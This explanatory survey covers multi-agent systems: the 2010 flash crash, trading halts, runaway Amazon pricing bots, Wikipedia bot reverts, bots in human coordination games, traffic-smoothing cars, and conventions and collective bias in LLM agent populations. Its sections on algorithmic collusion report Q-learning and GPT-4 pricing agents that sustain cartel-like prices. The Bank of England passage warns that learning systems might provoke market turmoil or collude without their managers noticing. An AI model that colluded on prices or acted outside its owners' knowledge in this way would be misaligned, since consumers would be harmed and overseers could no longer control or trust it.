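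Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, nevertheless thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. They examined the whole order book millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no relation to later price movements. Their draft appeared before Sarao's admission but does not conflict with it, because he admitted only that he had added to an imbalance, not that the market would have avoided the crash without him.

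Another weakness may have been a broken link between markets. Traders who buy in one market and sell in another normally connect a large seller to buyers everywhere. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) offers what it calls suggestive evidence that this link broke down that afternoon. Without it, as Menkveld (2017) explains, a large seller in one market meets only the buyers who happen to be there.

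Even the recovery has more than one possible explanation. CME Group credits the five-second pause, during which traders could place or withdraw orders but no trades took place. Aldrich and colleagues point out that public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had become increasingly delayed since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues tentatively suggest that traders withdrew because they could not trust their data and returned when they could, but accept that the pause may still have been necessary.

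The best-supported explanation is still the joint report's, that a large program traded without regard to price when the market was thin and traders were nervous. But nobody can rerun the afternoon with one of these factors removed, and outside researchers have never seen the code of the programs involved.

### Price limits and trading halts

After the crash, US exchanges first tried pausing trading in single shares, then replaced those pauses in 2013 with a system called limit up-limit down, which sets a band around each share's recent average price and blocks trades outside it. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the system permanent.

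The evidence that such limits help is moderately good. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, brief price swings were rarer than before single shares had any limits. Whether the new system worked better than the earlier trading pauses depended on their method. Another analysis by SEC economists found that clearly erroneous trades had not fallen compared with the earlier system, and that pauses had increased in the class of securities that generally includes smaller companies.

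The rules themselves caused some of those pauses. If a share did not trade in the opening auction, the system could centre the band on a misleading price and halt trading unnecessarily. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that pauses fell by more than 75% once the exchanges corrected this. The bands were also twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, and a disproportionate number of pauses came at or just after 9:45, when the bands halved in width.

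The exchanges proposed to use the narrower bands from the opening. Based on past data, this could have quadrupled the number of times that shares hit their limits, but the exchanges expected traders to adjust their programs. The SEC accepted that nobody could practically measure this adjustment in advance, approved the change and asked for an analysis afterwards. Past data alone can't predict a safeguard's effect when traders adjust their programs in response to it.

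A separate rule stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Trading stopped at the 7% limit four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts appear to have calmed trading without causing harm.

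The group consisted of exchanges, the industry's own regulator and advisers from large trading firms. It could not observe how the same days would have gone without halts. The market closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12% and 5.2% on the four days, so on three of them it finished below the level that had triggered the halt. A halt gives people time to look for buyers and check their programs. It can't make shares worth more, and the bad news was real, so the low closing prices don't show that the halts failed.

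Newer trading systems could add risks that price bands were not designed for. In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models might take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also warned that a more autonomous system that learns from results might find that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely, or might learn to collude without its managers intending or noticing it. The committee presented these as possible risks, not as events that had already happened.

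### A fly book for $23 million

Two programs are enough for a runaway price. In April 2011 a colleague of the biologist Michael Eisen wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found two new ones on Amazon for about $1.7 million and $2.2 million. Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, the first seller set its price to 0.9983 times the second seller's. The second then set its price to 1.270589 times the first's. Over a full round, each price therefore grew by a factor of

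0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

or about 27%. After ten rounds, the prices had grown almost elevenfold, to $18.7 million and $23.7 million. Then somebody apparently noticed, and the first seller's price dropped to $106.23. At 27% a day, a book that starts at $50 takes only 55 days to reach $23.7 million.

Both rules make sense on their own. Eisen guessed that the first seller had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. He thought the second probably did not have it, and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer at a higher price, planning to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in. As with the braking cars on the ring road, the outcome depends on whether a ratio is above or below one. Here that ratio is the product of the two sellers' multipliers. With the first seller at 0.9983, any markup by the second above about 0.17% sends both prices up without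 limit, and any smaller markup sends them towards zero. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb, but an owner looking at only one of the rules had no reason to add a limit.

### High prices without an agreement

The booksellers' prices were so absurd that somebody was bound to notice. Programs that learn to keep prices moderately too high are harder to detect. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two sellers of similar products. Each unit cost 1 to make. The price would be about 1.47 if the sellers competed in the usual way, and about 1.92 if they acted as a single monopoly.

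Each seller used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each action has turned out to be. The programs could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries in each table. After every round, a program updated one entry:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

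Here *s* is the last pair of prices, *a* the price the program chose, *π* the profit it then made, and *s*′ the new pair of prices. The last term is the best value in the table for that new situation, and *δ*, set at 0.95, is the weight given to future profits. *α* controls how quickly new results replace old ones. The programs often tried random prices at first, then did so less and less. They could not send each other messages, and their code contained no instructions about cooperation.

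In the main example, the two programs ended up with 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over ordinary competition. The share was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices climbed back over the next few rounds. Human cartels hold together through the same kind of retaliation, which makes undercutting unattractive. The retaliation also suggests that prices were high not just because the programs had failed to learn how to compete.

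Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average in the main example, which is about 19 months at one price change a minute and over 2,300 years at one a day. Calvano and colleagues answer that firms could train their programs in simulations first. But Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that the high prices broke down when programs met rivals they had not trained with, unless the researchers restricted the strategies available to them. Real markets also have changing costs, new competitors and customers who shop around.

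Evidence from outside simulations comes from German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to a public database. In their 2020 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how often a station altered its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. Margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations with competitors nearby, but not at those without any. In areas with just two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28%, starting about a year later.

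Better demand forecasts don't easily explain this pattern, because they should have helped isolated stations too. The delay also fits gradual learning. But the researchers had to guess which stations used the software and could not see what the programs did, so the evidence that competition weakened is stronger than the evidence for how it happened. Tsvetkova and colleagues also report that, in experiments, Q-learning programs often colluded more than people did in small markets, and that markets mixing programs with people were more collusive than markets of people alone.

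The objection about learning time applies much less to language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two GPT-4 sellers in a market much like Calvano's. Each round, the model received past prices and profits and its own earlier notes, then chose a price. Prices were well above the competitive level within 300 rounds, whereas Q-learning had needed hundreds of thousands.

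The wording of the instructions affected prices considerably. Both versions asked for high long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. One version also pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and it led to lower prices, though they were still above the competitive level. The models often wrote in their notes about wanting to avoid a price war, and the researchers found evidence that this concern helped keep prices up. GPT-4 is now an old model, and an unchanging market with two sellers is much simpler than the one a supermarket faces, so we can't use the experiment to predict how much prices would rise elsewhere. It does show that an owner who asks only for profit may get something like a cartel. Competition law is hard to apply to this outcome because it mostly forbids agreements between firms, and there was no agreement here.

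### When Wikipedia's bots seemed to fight

Programs that appear to be in conflict may not be, just as high prices do not by themselves show that sellers are colluding. Wikipedia's volunteers run bots, programs that do routine jobs such as repairing links and removing vandalism. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied how often these bots undid one another's work in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. They counted an edit as a revert if it restored a page to an earlier version.

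Over those ten years, a bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human editor reverted other people about three times. The average for bots was 24 in the German edition and 185 in the Portuguese one. Pairs of bots often reverted each other about equally, and some exchanges went on for years. The paper described these as sterile fights between well-meaning programs, and newspapers reported on a hidden war among Wikipedia's bots.

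One weakness of the comparison with people is that a bot may make many thousands of edits, while most people make only a few. A more serious problem is that a revert doesn't necessarily mean a conflict. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis, then used their own knowledge of Wikipedia and the comments bots leave with their edits to examine what the bots had been doing. They found that the vast majority of the supposed fights were routine, often cooperative maintenance, and that genuine conflicts were rare.

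Redirects show how this can happen. Suppose the page "Aeroplane" sends readers to "Airplane", and editors then rename that article "Fixed-wing aircraft". A bot updates the redirect to the new name. A year later the editors restore the old title, and another bot points the redirect back to "Airplane". The redirect page is now identical to its earlier version, so the change counts as one bot reverting another. But both bots worked correctly, and any disagreement was among the people who chose the title.

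Links between Wikipedia's language editions produced many more cases. Each article used to carry its own list of links to articles on the same subject in other languages, and bots updated these lists as articles appeared, merged or changed names. In 2013 Wikipedia moved the links to a central database, and bots removed the old lists. When a bot deleted a link that another bot had added, it could restore an earlier version of the page, so the planned clean-up also looked like conflict between bots.

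A revert count measures only how often a page's text returned to an earlier state. Two programs that revert each other are fighting only if they are pursuing incompatible results at the same time. The interval between their edits is some evidence of this, since two bots that undo each other within minutes are more likely to be stuck in a loop than two whose edits are a year apart. The edit comments are often better evidence, because a comment such as "fixing double redirect" shows which task to check.

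## What happens when software agents join groups of people?

The flash crash happened only once, but in an experiment researchers can add machines to some groups of people, leave others without them and compare the results. Adding a few machines has helped groups solve puzzles and drive more smoothly, but in other cases machines have magnified people's errors or made their work more alike.

### A little randomness in a colouring game

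In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) gave groups of people a puzzle. Each player had a position in a network of 20 and chose green, orange or purple. The group succeeded when no two connected players had the same colour. Players could change colour at any time but saw only their own colour and those of their direct contacts. They had five minutes, and their pay depended on how quickly the group succeeded.

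A group can get stuck even when everyone plays sensibly. Suppose Ann and Ben are contacts and both green, and each also has one orange contact and one purple contact. Neither can avoid a clash by changing colour, because every colour clashes with somebody. The other players have no clashes, so they don't move either. One way out is for Ann to turn orange, even though she gains nothing by it. She now clashes with her orange contact, Carl, instead of with Ben. If Carl's only other contact is purple, he can turn green, and the last clash disappears. In harder cases, the number of clashes has to rise for a while before it can fall to zero.

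In some groups, bots replaced three of the 20 players, and the researchers did not tell the other 17. Each bot made a decision every 1.5 seconds, about as fast as people typically reacted. It switched colour if this would reduce its clashes and otherwise kept the same one. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked one of the three colours at random in 10% or 30% of their decisions. The bots occupied the three positions with the most contacts, the three with the fewest, or three random ones. There were 20 groups for each of the nine combinations of randomness and position, and another 30 groups had no bots.

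Without bots, 20 of the 30 groups solved the puzzle in time, and the median time was 232 seconds. With 10% randomness and the bots in the best-connected positions, 17 of 20 groups solved it, and the median time fell by 56% to 103 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position was clearly better than people alone.

With 10% randomness, each bot makes a random choice about once every 15 seconds, so its contacts have some time to adjust before the next one. With 30%, it makes one every five seconds. Only the bots with 10% randomness both reduced the number of clashes and shortened the ones that no single player could fix. Well-connected bots with no randomness reduced the number of clashes, but the ones that no single player could fix lasted longer. Bots with 30% randomness shortened those clashes but caused more clashes overall.

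The bots also changed how people played. When the bots never acted randomly, people made fewer random moves themselves and got stuck more often. Bots that acted randomly 30% of the time made even players at the edge of the network more erratic. When the rate was 10%, the best-connected people played more randomly and those at the edge less so, and persistent clashes became rarer even between people who had no link to a bot.

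The evidence that these bots helped is fairly good, but the best amount of randomness is uncertain. If bots made no difference, at least one of nine independent comparisons would look this strong about one time in eight. But a test of all the conditions together also found a difference, and 340 more people, playing with the same kind of bots on a matched set of 20 networks, solved the puzzle about as fast. Shirado and Christakis tried only three levels of randomness, so 5% or 20% might work better than 10%. The bots helped most in networks with few solutions, and an easy puzzle leaves them little to improve.

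Bots can also help by changing who interacts with whom. In Shirado and Christakis (2020), *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public-goods game, in which players can pay to benefit others. In some networks, bots using only local knowledge intervened in people's choice of partners. Cooperation in those networks rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the course of the game, and even a single bot could be enough to raise it.

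### One steady car in a traffic wave

Traffic on a ring road can jam without any obstacle. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested whether one car could undo such a jam. They put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring and told the drivers to close any gap that opened ahead, to keep them from smoothing the traffic themselves. Once a stop-and-go wave had formed, software took control of one car's speed while a person kept steering.

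The software held a steady speed and slowed only when safety required it. A car that drives at the traffic's average speed covers the same distance as its neighbours with less braking. The gap in front of it grows when the car ahead speeds up and shrinks when that car brakes, so the gap absorbs the wave of braking before it reaches the cars behind.

In one run, the researchers changed the steady speed every minute or so:

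| Speed control of the one car | Spread of all cars' speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, wave present | 3.31 | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| Software, 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| Software, 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| Software, 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
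| Software, 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| Software, 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| Human driver again | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

When the controlled car's target speed was 7.5 metres per second, the spread of speeds was 81% smaller than during the original wave, and the cars used 43% less fuel. At 8.0 metres per second, the controlled car was faster than the traffic, so it kept catching up and braking. The wave came back, and much of the benefit was lost.

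The evidence for better traffic flow is weaker than the evidence for smoother traffic. In one run, the most cars passed per hour after the human driver had taken over again. In another, with different software, the flow fell by 2.5% even though the spread of speeds fell by 55%. In a third, a trained driver halved the spread of speeds without automation by holding 16 miles per hour whenever it was safe. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the driving rule, whether a person or a program follows it.

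A motorway is a harder test, since drivers can change lanes and the traffic does not go round in a circle. In November 2022, researchers put 100 cars with wave-smoothing software into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where 276 cameras recorded a four-mile stretch. They expected these cars to make up only 1–3% of the traffic.

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, followed one of the controlled cars through a single wave. Speed variance among cars up to 400 metres behind it was 52% lower than among those up to 1,400 metres in front. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave passed straight through. But the oscillations began again about 600 metres behind the controlled car, and over the full 1,400 metres behind it the variance was 5% higher than in front.

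The 52% fall is also in variance, the square of the standard deviation, so it looks larger than it would on the scale used for the ring results. The standard deviation fell from about 4.4 to 3.1 metres per second, or 31%, compared with 81% in the best stretch on the ring. There was also only one run, so some of the difference between the cars in front and those behind may have been chance.

The trial could not show whether all 100 cars together improved the traffic. Waves still crossed the road, as the researchers had expected with so few controlled cars. The software was on for 38% of the time on one day and 78% on the next. An area of high fuel use on the first day coincided with a cluster of cars whose software was off. This is consistent with the software helping, but traffic differs from day to day for many other reasons. A better test would switch the software on and off at random over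 many mornings.

### Shared errors and similar stories

Machines can also make a group's judgement worse, especially when they have learned from people's mistakes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the faces looked more happy or more sad on average. The correct answers were evenly split, but people answered "more sad" about 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it chose "more sad" about 65% of the time.

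A new group of people then gave their own answers, saw the program's answers and could change their own. Before they had seen any of the program's answers, they answered "more sad" half the time. By the end, they chose it about 56% of the time, even before seeing the program's answer to a question. People who instead saw other people's answers did not become significantly more biased.

A program can amplify a slight bias because guessing the more common answer in hard cases makes it right more often. If the people it influences then supply new training data, the next version may start from a stronger bias. Glickman and Sharot tested one round of this loop, from people to program and back to people, so their experiment does not show how far the bias would grow over many rounds. In another of their tasks, however, people became more accurate after working with an accurate program.

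A group's work can also become less varied even when every member benefits. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with GPT-4's help as more creative and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained most. But these stories were also more similar to one another than those that people wrote alone.

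The writers never met, so the similarity between their stories is a correlated response to a shared source, the AI model. No single writer could notice it, but it matters to a publisher who wants a hundred different stories. The experiment used one model, one short task and at most five ideas per writer. Different models or instructions might preserve more variety.

More recent experiments let language-model agents do part of the work. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired more than 2,000 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements. People working with an agent produced more advertisements each, with better text, while pairs of people produced better images. When the researchers ran the advertisements online, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. Because each team had only two members, the study can't show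 how an agent's influence would spread from one person to the next.

### How many agents are best?

The experiments with bots in networks tried only a few different numbers of bots. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, used mathematics and simulation to ask what share of bots would best promote cooperation. In the simplest version of their model, a simulated person who cooperates gives up an amount *c* so that a contact gains a larger amount *b*, and one who defects does neither. From time to time, each person copies the behaviour of a contact, with a slight preference for contacts who are doing well. The bots occupy random positions in the network, and people never copy them.

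The model has two kinds of bot. A neutral bot gives nothing to anyone. A responsive bot rewards a cooperator with *b* − *c*, the same gain as two cooperators make from each other, and gives a defector nothing. If everyone has *k* contacts, and *b*/*c* is less than *k*, defection does better in a network without bots. The share of responsive bots then has to exceed

*p*\* = (*kc*/*b* − 1) / (*k* − 1)

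for cooperation to be more common than defection in the long run. For neutral bots, one divides this share by *c*/*b*, which makes it larger.

Suppose each member has four contacts and cooperating costs two-sevenths of the benefit. Then the minimum is about 5% for responsive bots and 17% for neutral ones. With responsive bots, the paper's approximate formula gives these long-run levels of cooperation among the people:

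| Share of bots in the network | Share of people who cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 42% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 40% | 78% |
| 50% | 77% |

In simulations of 800 members with the same settings, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40–50% of the network and then declined.

Even a few neutral bots help, because they separate some cooperators from the defectors who would exploit them. But too many bots of either kind also separate people from one another, so cooperators can no longer form clusters and defectors have fewer cooperators to copy. If nearly every contact is a bot, copying no longer matters, and the model's occasional random changes of behaviour leave about half of the people cooperating.

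This result is theoretical, and no human subjects took part. The formula assumes that success has only a very small effect on whom people copy. Real people may copy the bots, resent them or start ignoring them. Fu and colleagues tried some variations, including bots that people could copy and agents that ran on language models, but the people in these versions were simulated too.

The model's main prediction is that cooperation rises and then falls as the share of bots grows. To test it, an experiment would have to randomly assign many groups of real people to several shares of bots, from none to well over half, and count cooperation only among the people. Confirming the prediction would require a clear fall after the rise, not just a levelling off. Groups with neutral bots would show how much of the effect comes from separating people and how much from rewarding cooperation. The colouring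 experiment can't test the prediction, because whenever it used bots, they made up 15% of the network.

### How people respond to the machines

Bots can help a group even when people know they are bots. The 340 extra players in the colouring game knew that they were playing with bots, and their solving times did not differ significantly from those of players who did not know. Shirado and Christakis report that the bots that influenced people's choice of partners also worked when labelled as bots. In other experiments, people cooperated less once they knew that their partner was a program. In the colouring game, at least, players had nothing to gain by exploiting a bot, because everyone's pay depended on the same result.

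People may dislike a machine that helps them. In the colouring game, players were less satisfied with their contacts the more randomly the bots behaved, even though some randomness made the group faster. If people could choose their contacts, they might drop the bots that were helping them most.

Other drivers can undo the benefit of a car that smooths stop-and-go waves. Such a car may need a gap of up to 320 metres to absorb a wave, according to Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*. In earlier field tests, other drivers cut into such gaps, and impatient drivers behind followed too closely. Ji and colleagues therefore limited the extra gap to about 160 metres and used nine weeks of traffic data from Interstate 24 to calculate what smoothing could save. Passenger cars would emit 10–14% less carbon dioxide, depending on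 the lane. But the calculation smooths recorded journeys and does not simulate how other drivers would react, so the real saving could be smaller.

The number of bots, their positions and the rule they follow all affect the outcome, and people adjust their behaviour to all three. Someone who has tested three bots in a group of 20 can't multiply the benefit by ten to predict the effect of 30 bots in a group of 200, because people in the larger group may behave differently.

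## What do groups of language-model agents do that one agent does not?

Because language-model agents can be reset, researchers can run a whole population of them a thousand times and count how often each outcome occurs. Researchers have mostly used very simple tasks, in which agents choose between words or decide whether to cooperate. Populations in these tasks often agreed on one word without being asked to, and some settled on a word that a single agent was less likely to choose.

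### How the naming game works

In the naming game, which Centola and colleagues used to study tipping points, randomly paired players earn points for choosing the same word. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language-model agents play it. One game goes as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of the allowed names in random order, and a record of its own last five games. The record shows what it played, what its partner played and how many points it got.
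3. Both agents choose a name at the same time.
4. If the names match, each gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. The result goes into both records, and anything older than five games drops out.

The instructions describe a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and don't mention a population or a change of partner. Players earn points only for agreeing within their pair, so any agreement on a name across the whole population is a by-product.

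Each population ran on a single model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three generations of Meta's Llama. In the main experiment, 24 agents chose among ten letters. At first, pairs rarely chose the same letter and several letters were about equally popular, but then one letter became dominant. This happened with all four models, and within about 30 games per agent for all but the oldest model. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing among all 26 letters.

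In a simpler version with only two letters, Q and M, Ashery and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 chose each letter after each possible history. With no history, it chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from tossing a coin.

After a failure, this model nearly always switches to the letter its partner played, and after a success it nearly always repeats its own. Suppose that in the first round agent A plays Q and agent B plays M, so both lose points, while agents C and D both play M and gain points. In the next round, A meets C and B meets D. A chooses M with a probability of 95% and C stays with M, so they probably match. B switches to Q and D repeats M, so both lose points.

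B has now failed once with each letter and seen each letter once. B next chooses M with a probability of 85%, even though this history seems to favour neither letter.

### A bias that the first choice does not reveal

B's preference for M shows up when one compares each history with its mirror image, in which the two letters change places. The table gives the probability that Llama 3.1 chooses a letter X after two games, first when X is M and then when X is Q:

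| Last two games | Chooses X if X is M | Chooses X if X is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matched on X twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Played the other letter against X, then matched on X | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Played X against the other letter, then the other letter against X | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched on X, then played X against the other letter | 15.9% | 6.4% |

M does better in every row, whereas the two columns of percentages would be the same if the model treated the letters alike. Averaged over these eight histories, the probability of choosing M in the third game is 56.3%. Agents then meet M, match on it and repeat it more often, so its early lead grows, much as it did for songs in the Music Lab experiment. Those songs got ahead by luck, but M gets ahead because the model's responses favour it every time.

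Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, a group preference that differs from its members' initial preferences. When the choice was between the letters Q and M, none of the four models showed a significant preference in its first choice, but populations of each model favoured one of the letters. With ten letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 again showed no significant preference at first, but their populations settled on some letters more often than others. There is less evidence for the ten-letter result, which comes from only 27 runs for Claude and 20 for Llama 2.

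The individual agents did have a bias, but not in their first choice, which is what the test measured. The bias was in how the model responds to certain histories of play, which an agent normally acquires by playing others. A tester could find it in a single agent by supplying invented histories, but would still need a simulation or a calculation to work out how often a whole population would end up with M.

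The same bias affects how easily a committed minority can overturn an established name. Ashery and colleagues let a population settle on one letter, then added agents that always played the other. The critical mass needed to overturn the established letter ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%. Favoured letters were harder to dislodge, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. The percentages for different models are only roughly comparable, because the populations that gave the 2% result were larger and their agents remembered three games instead of five. But the range is wide enough to show that the 25% found with human players can't be carried over to language models.

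### How group size changes the outcome

The same three researchers and a fourth, Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, then varied the number of agents. Running a language model for every choice in a population of thousands would have been far too expensive. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this by measuring the model's response function once and reusing it. (Flint is the Ashery of the earlier paper.)

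With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers gave the model each history and read off the scores *w*₁ and *w*₂ that it assigned to the two words just before answering. They turned the scores into a probability:

*P*(first word) = exp(*w*₁/*T*) / [exp(*w*₁/*T*) + exp(*w*₂/*T*)]

Here *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. At a temperature of 0.5, a word whose score is one point higher has an 88% chance of being chosen. A simulated agent then only has to look up its history in a table and draw a word at random with the listed probability. According to Quadir's announcement for City St George's, University of London, the simulated populations ranged from two agents to a million.

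The shortcut seems reliable. In the preprint of the same paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the table with 1,000 ordinary replies from the model Phi-4 for each of 64 histories. The table differed significantly from the replies for four histories, and about three would be expected by chance. The team also tested populations of several sizes, made up of real Phi-4 and Llama agents, on three word pairs, and the results closely matched the simulations.

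The main study used Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B with eleven pairs of words, many of them names for social groups. In populations of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified some of them. Llama agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed populations that chose "Mexican" even more often.
- It created preferences from neutrality. GPT-4o agents opened with "White" and "African" about equally often, but their populations favoured "African".
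- It reversed some preferences. Both Llama and GPT-4o agents were more likely to open with "straight" than with "gay", but their populations more often settled on "gay".

The word a population converged on also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", and populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

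For every model and word pair, a larger population made the favoured word more likely to win. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. The outcome became certain with just two agents when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", but only with about ten thousand when Qwen chose between "Black" and "White".

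Group size matters because chance has less effect in a large group. If agents first choose between two words at random, the share choosing a given word typically differs from 50% by about ten percentage points among 24 agents, but by only half a point among 10,000. A ten-point imbalance can easily outweigh a slight bias towards the other word, but a half-point imbalance almost never will.

For Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay", the reversal appeared only in groups of six or more, so tests of one agent, a pair or a group of four would have missed it. Flint and colleagues explain that a small group quickly settles on whichever word gets ahead in the first few games, so its choice mostly reflects its members' opening preferences. A larger group takes longer to settle, which gives the agents' later responses more influence. For these two words, the opening preferences and the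 later responses evidently favour different choices.

The words serve only as labels that two players try to match, and a match on any label earns the same points, so these results don't measure the models' opinions of social groups. Flint and colleagues also specify that the "misalignment" in their title means a gap between what single agents and groups choose, not a departure from human values.

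### A calculation for very large populations

When a population is large enough for luck to average out, an equation can replace the simulation. Flint and colleagues use mean-field theory, which replaces the many individual influences on an agent with their average. Let *xₖ* be the share of agents whose recorded history is *k*. Then

d*xₖ*/d*t* = −*xₖ* + Σᵢ Σⱼ *xᵢ* *xⱼ* *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*)

where

- d*xₖ*/d*t* is the rate at which that share changes;
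- *xᵢ* *xⱼ* is the probability that an agent with history *i* meets one with history *j*;
- *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the agent with history *i* comes away from this game with history *k*.

The share of agents with a given history grows as others acquire that history and shrinks as those who have it play again. For example, 49.2% of Llama 3.1 agents opened with Q and 50.8% with M. After one game each in a very large population, about 25% of agents (0.492 × 0.508) would remember playing Q against M.

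The population stops changing when, for every history, as many agents enter it as leave it. This happens when all agents remember only the same word, provided the model always repeats a word after such a history. This consensus is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For most combinations of model and words, either only consensus on the favoured word is stable or consensus on either word is. If both are stable, the starting position determines which word the population settles on, and a population of agents with no history settles on the favoured word.

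The mean-field equation also accounts for populations that never agree. Large Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more" stayed mixed, and under the equation neither consensus is stable for that pair. No one could have predicted this from the model's first choice alone. The equation assumes a well-mixed population, which real networks rarely are.

### How strongly agents follow a majority

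De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured how strongly agents follow a majority without the reward that pairs get for agreeing in the naming game. Half of the agents start with one opinion and half with another, and the opinions are just letters such as "k" and "z". At each step, one agent sees a list of all the others with their current opinions and replies with the opinion it supports. The letters swap places at random between steps, so a model's bias toward one letter can't decide the outcome.

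Let *m* be the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone holds the first opinion and 0 if the group is evenly split. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion closely followed

*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(*βm*)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β* is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so *m* is 0.2. An agent then chooses that opinion with a probability of 50% if *β* is 0, 60% if *β* is 1 and 77% if *β* is 3.

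When *β* is 1, agents choose an opinion with 60% support about 60% of the time, so a small majority stays about the same size on average. Small majorities tend to grow when *β* is above 1 and shrink back to an even split when it is below 1. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average direction of the others.

Full agreement takes a stronger force. Even if everyone holds the same opinion, the next agent to choose will pick the other one with a probability of about exp(−2*β*). In a group of *N* agents, this leaves fewer than one dissenter on average only if

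*β* > ½ ln *N*

The required force is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. So agreement gets harder as a group grows, and for most models the measured force also gets weaker. The critical group size is where the falling force meets the rising requirement:

| Model | Largest group likely to agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 1,000 (no limit found) |

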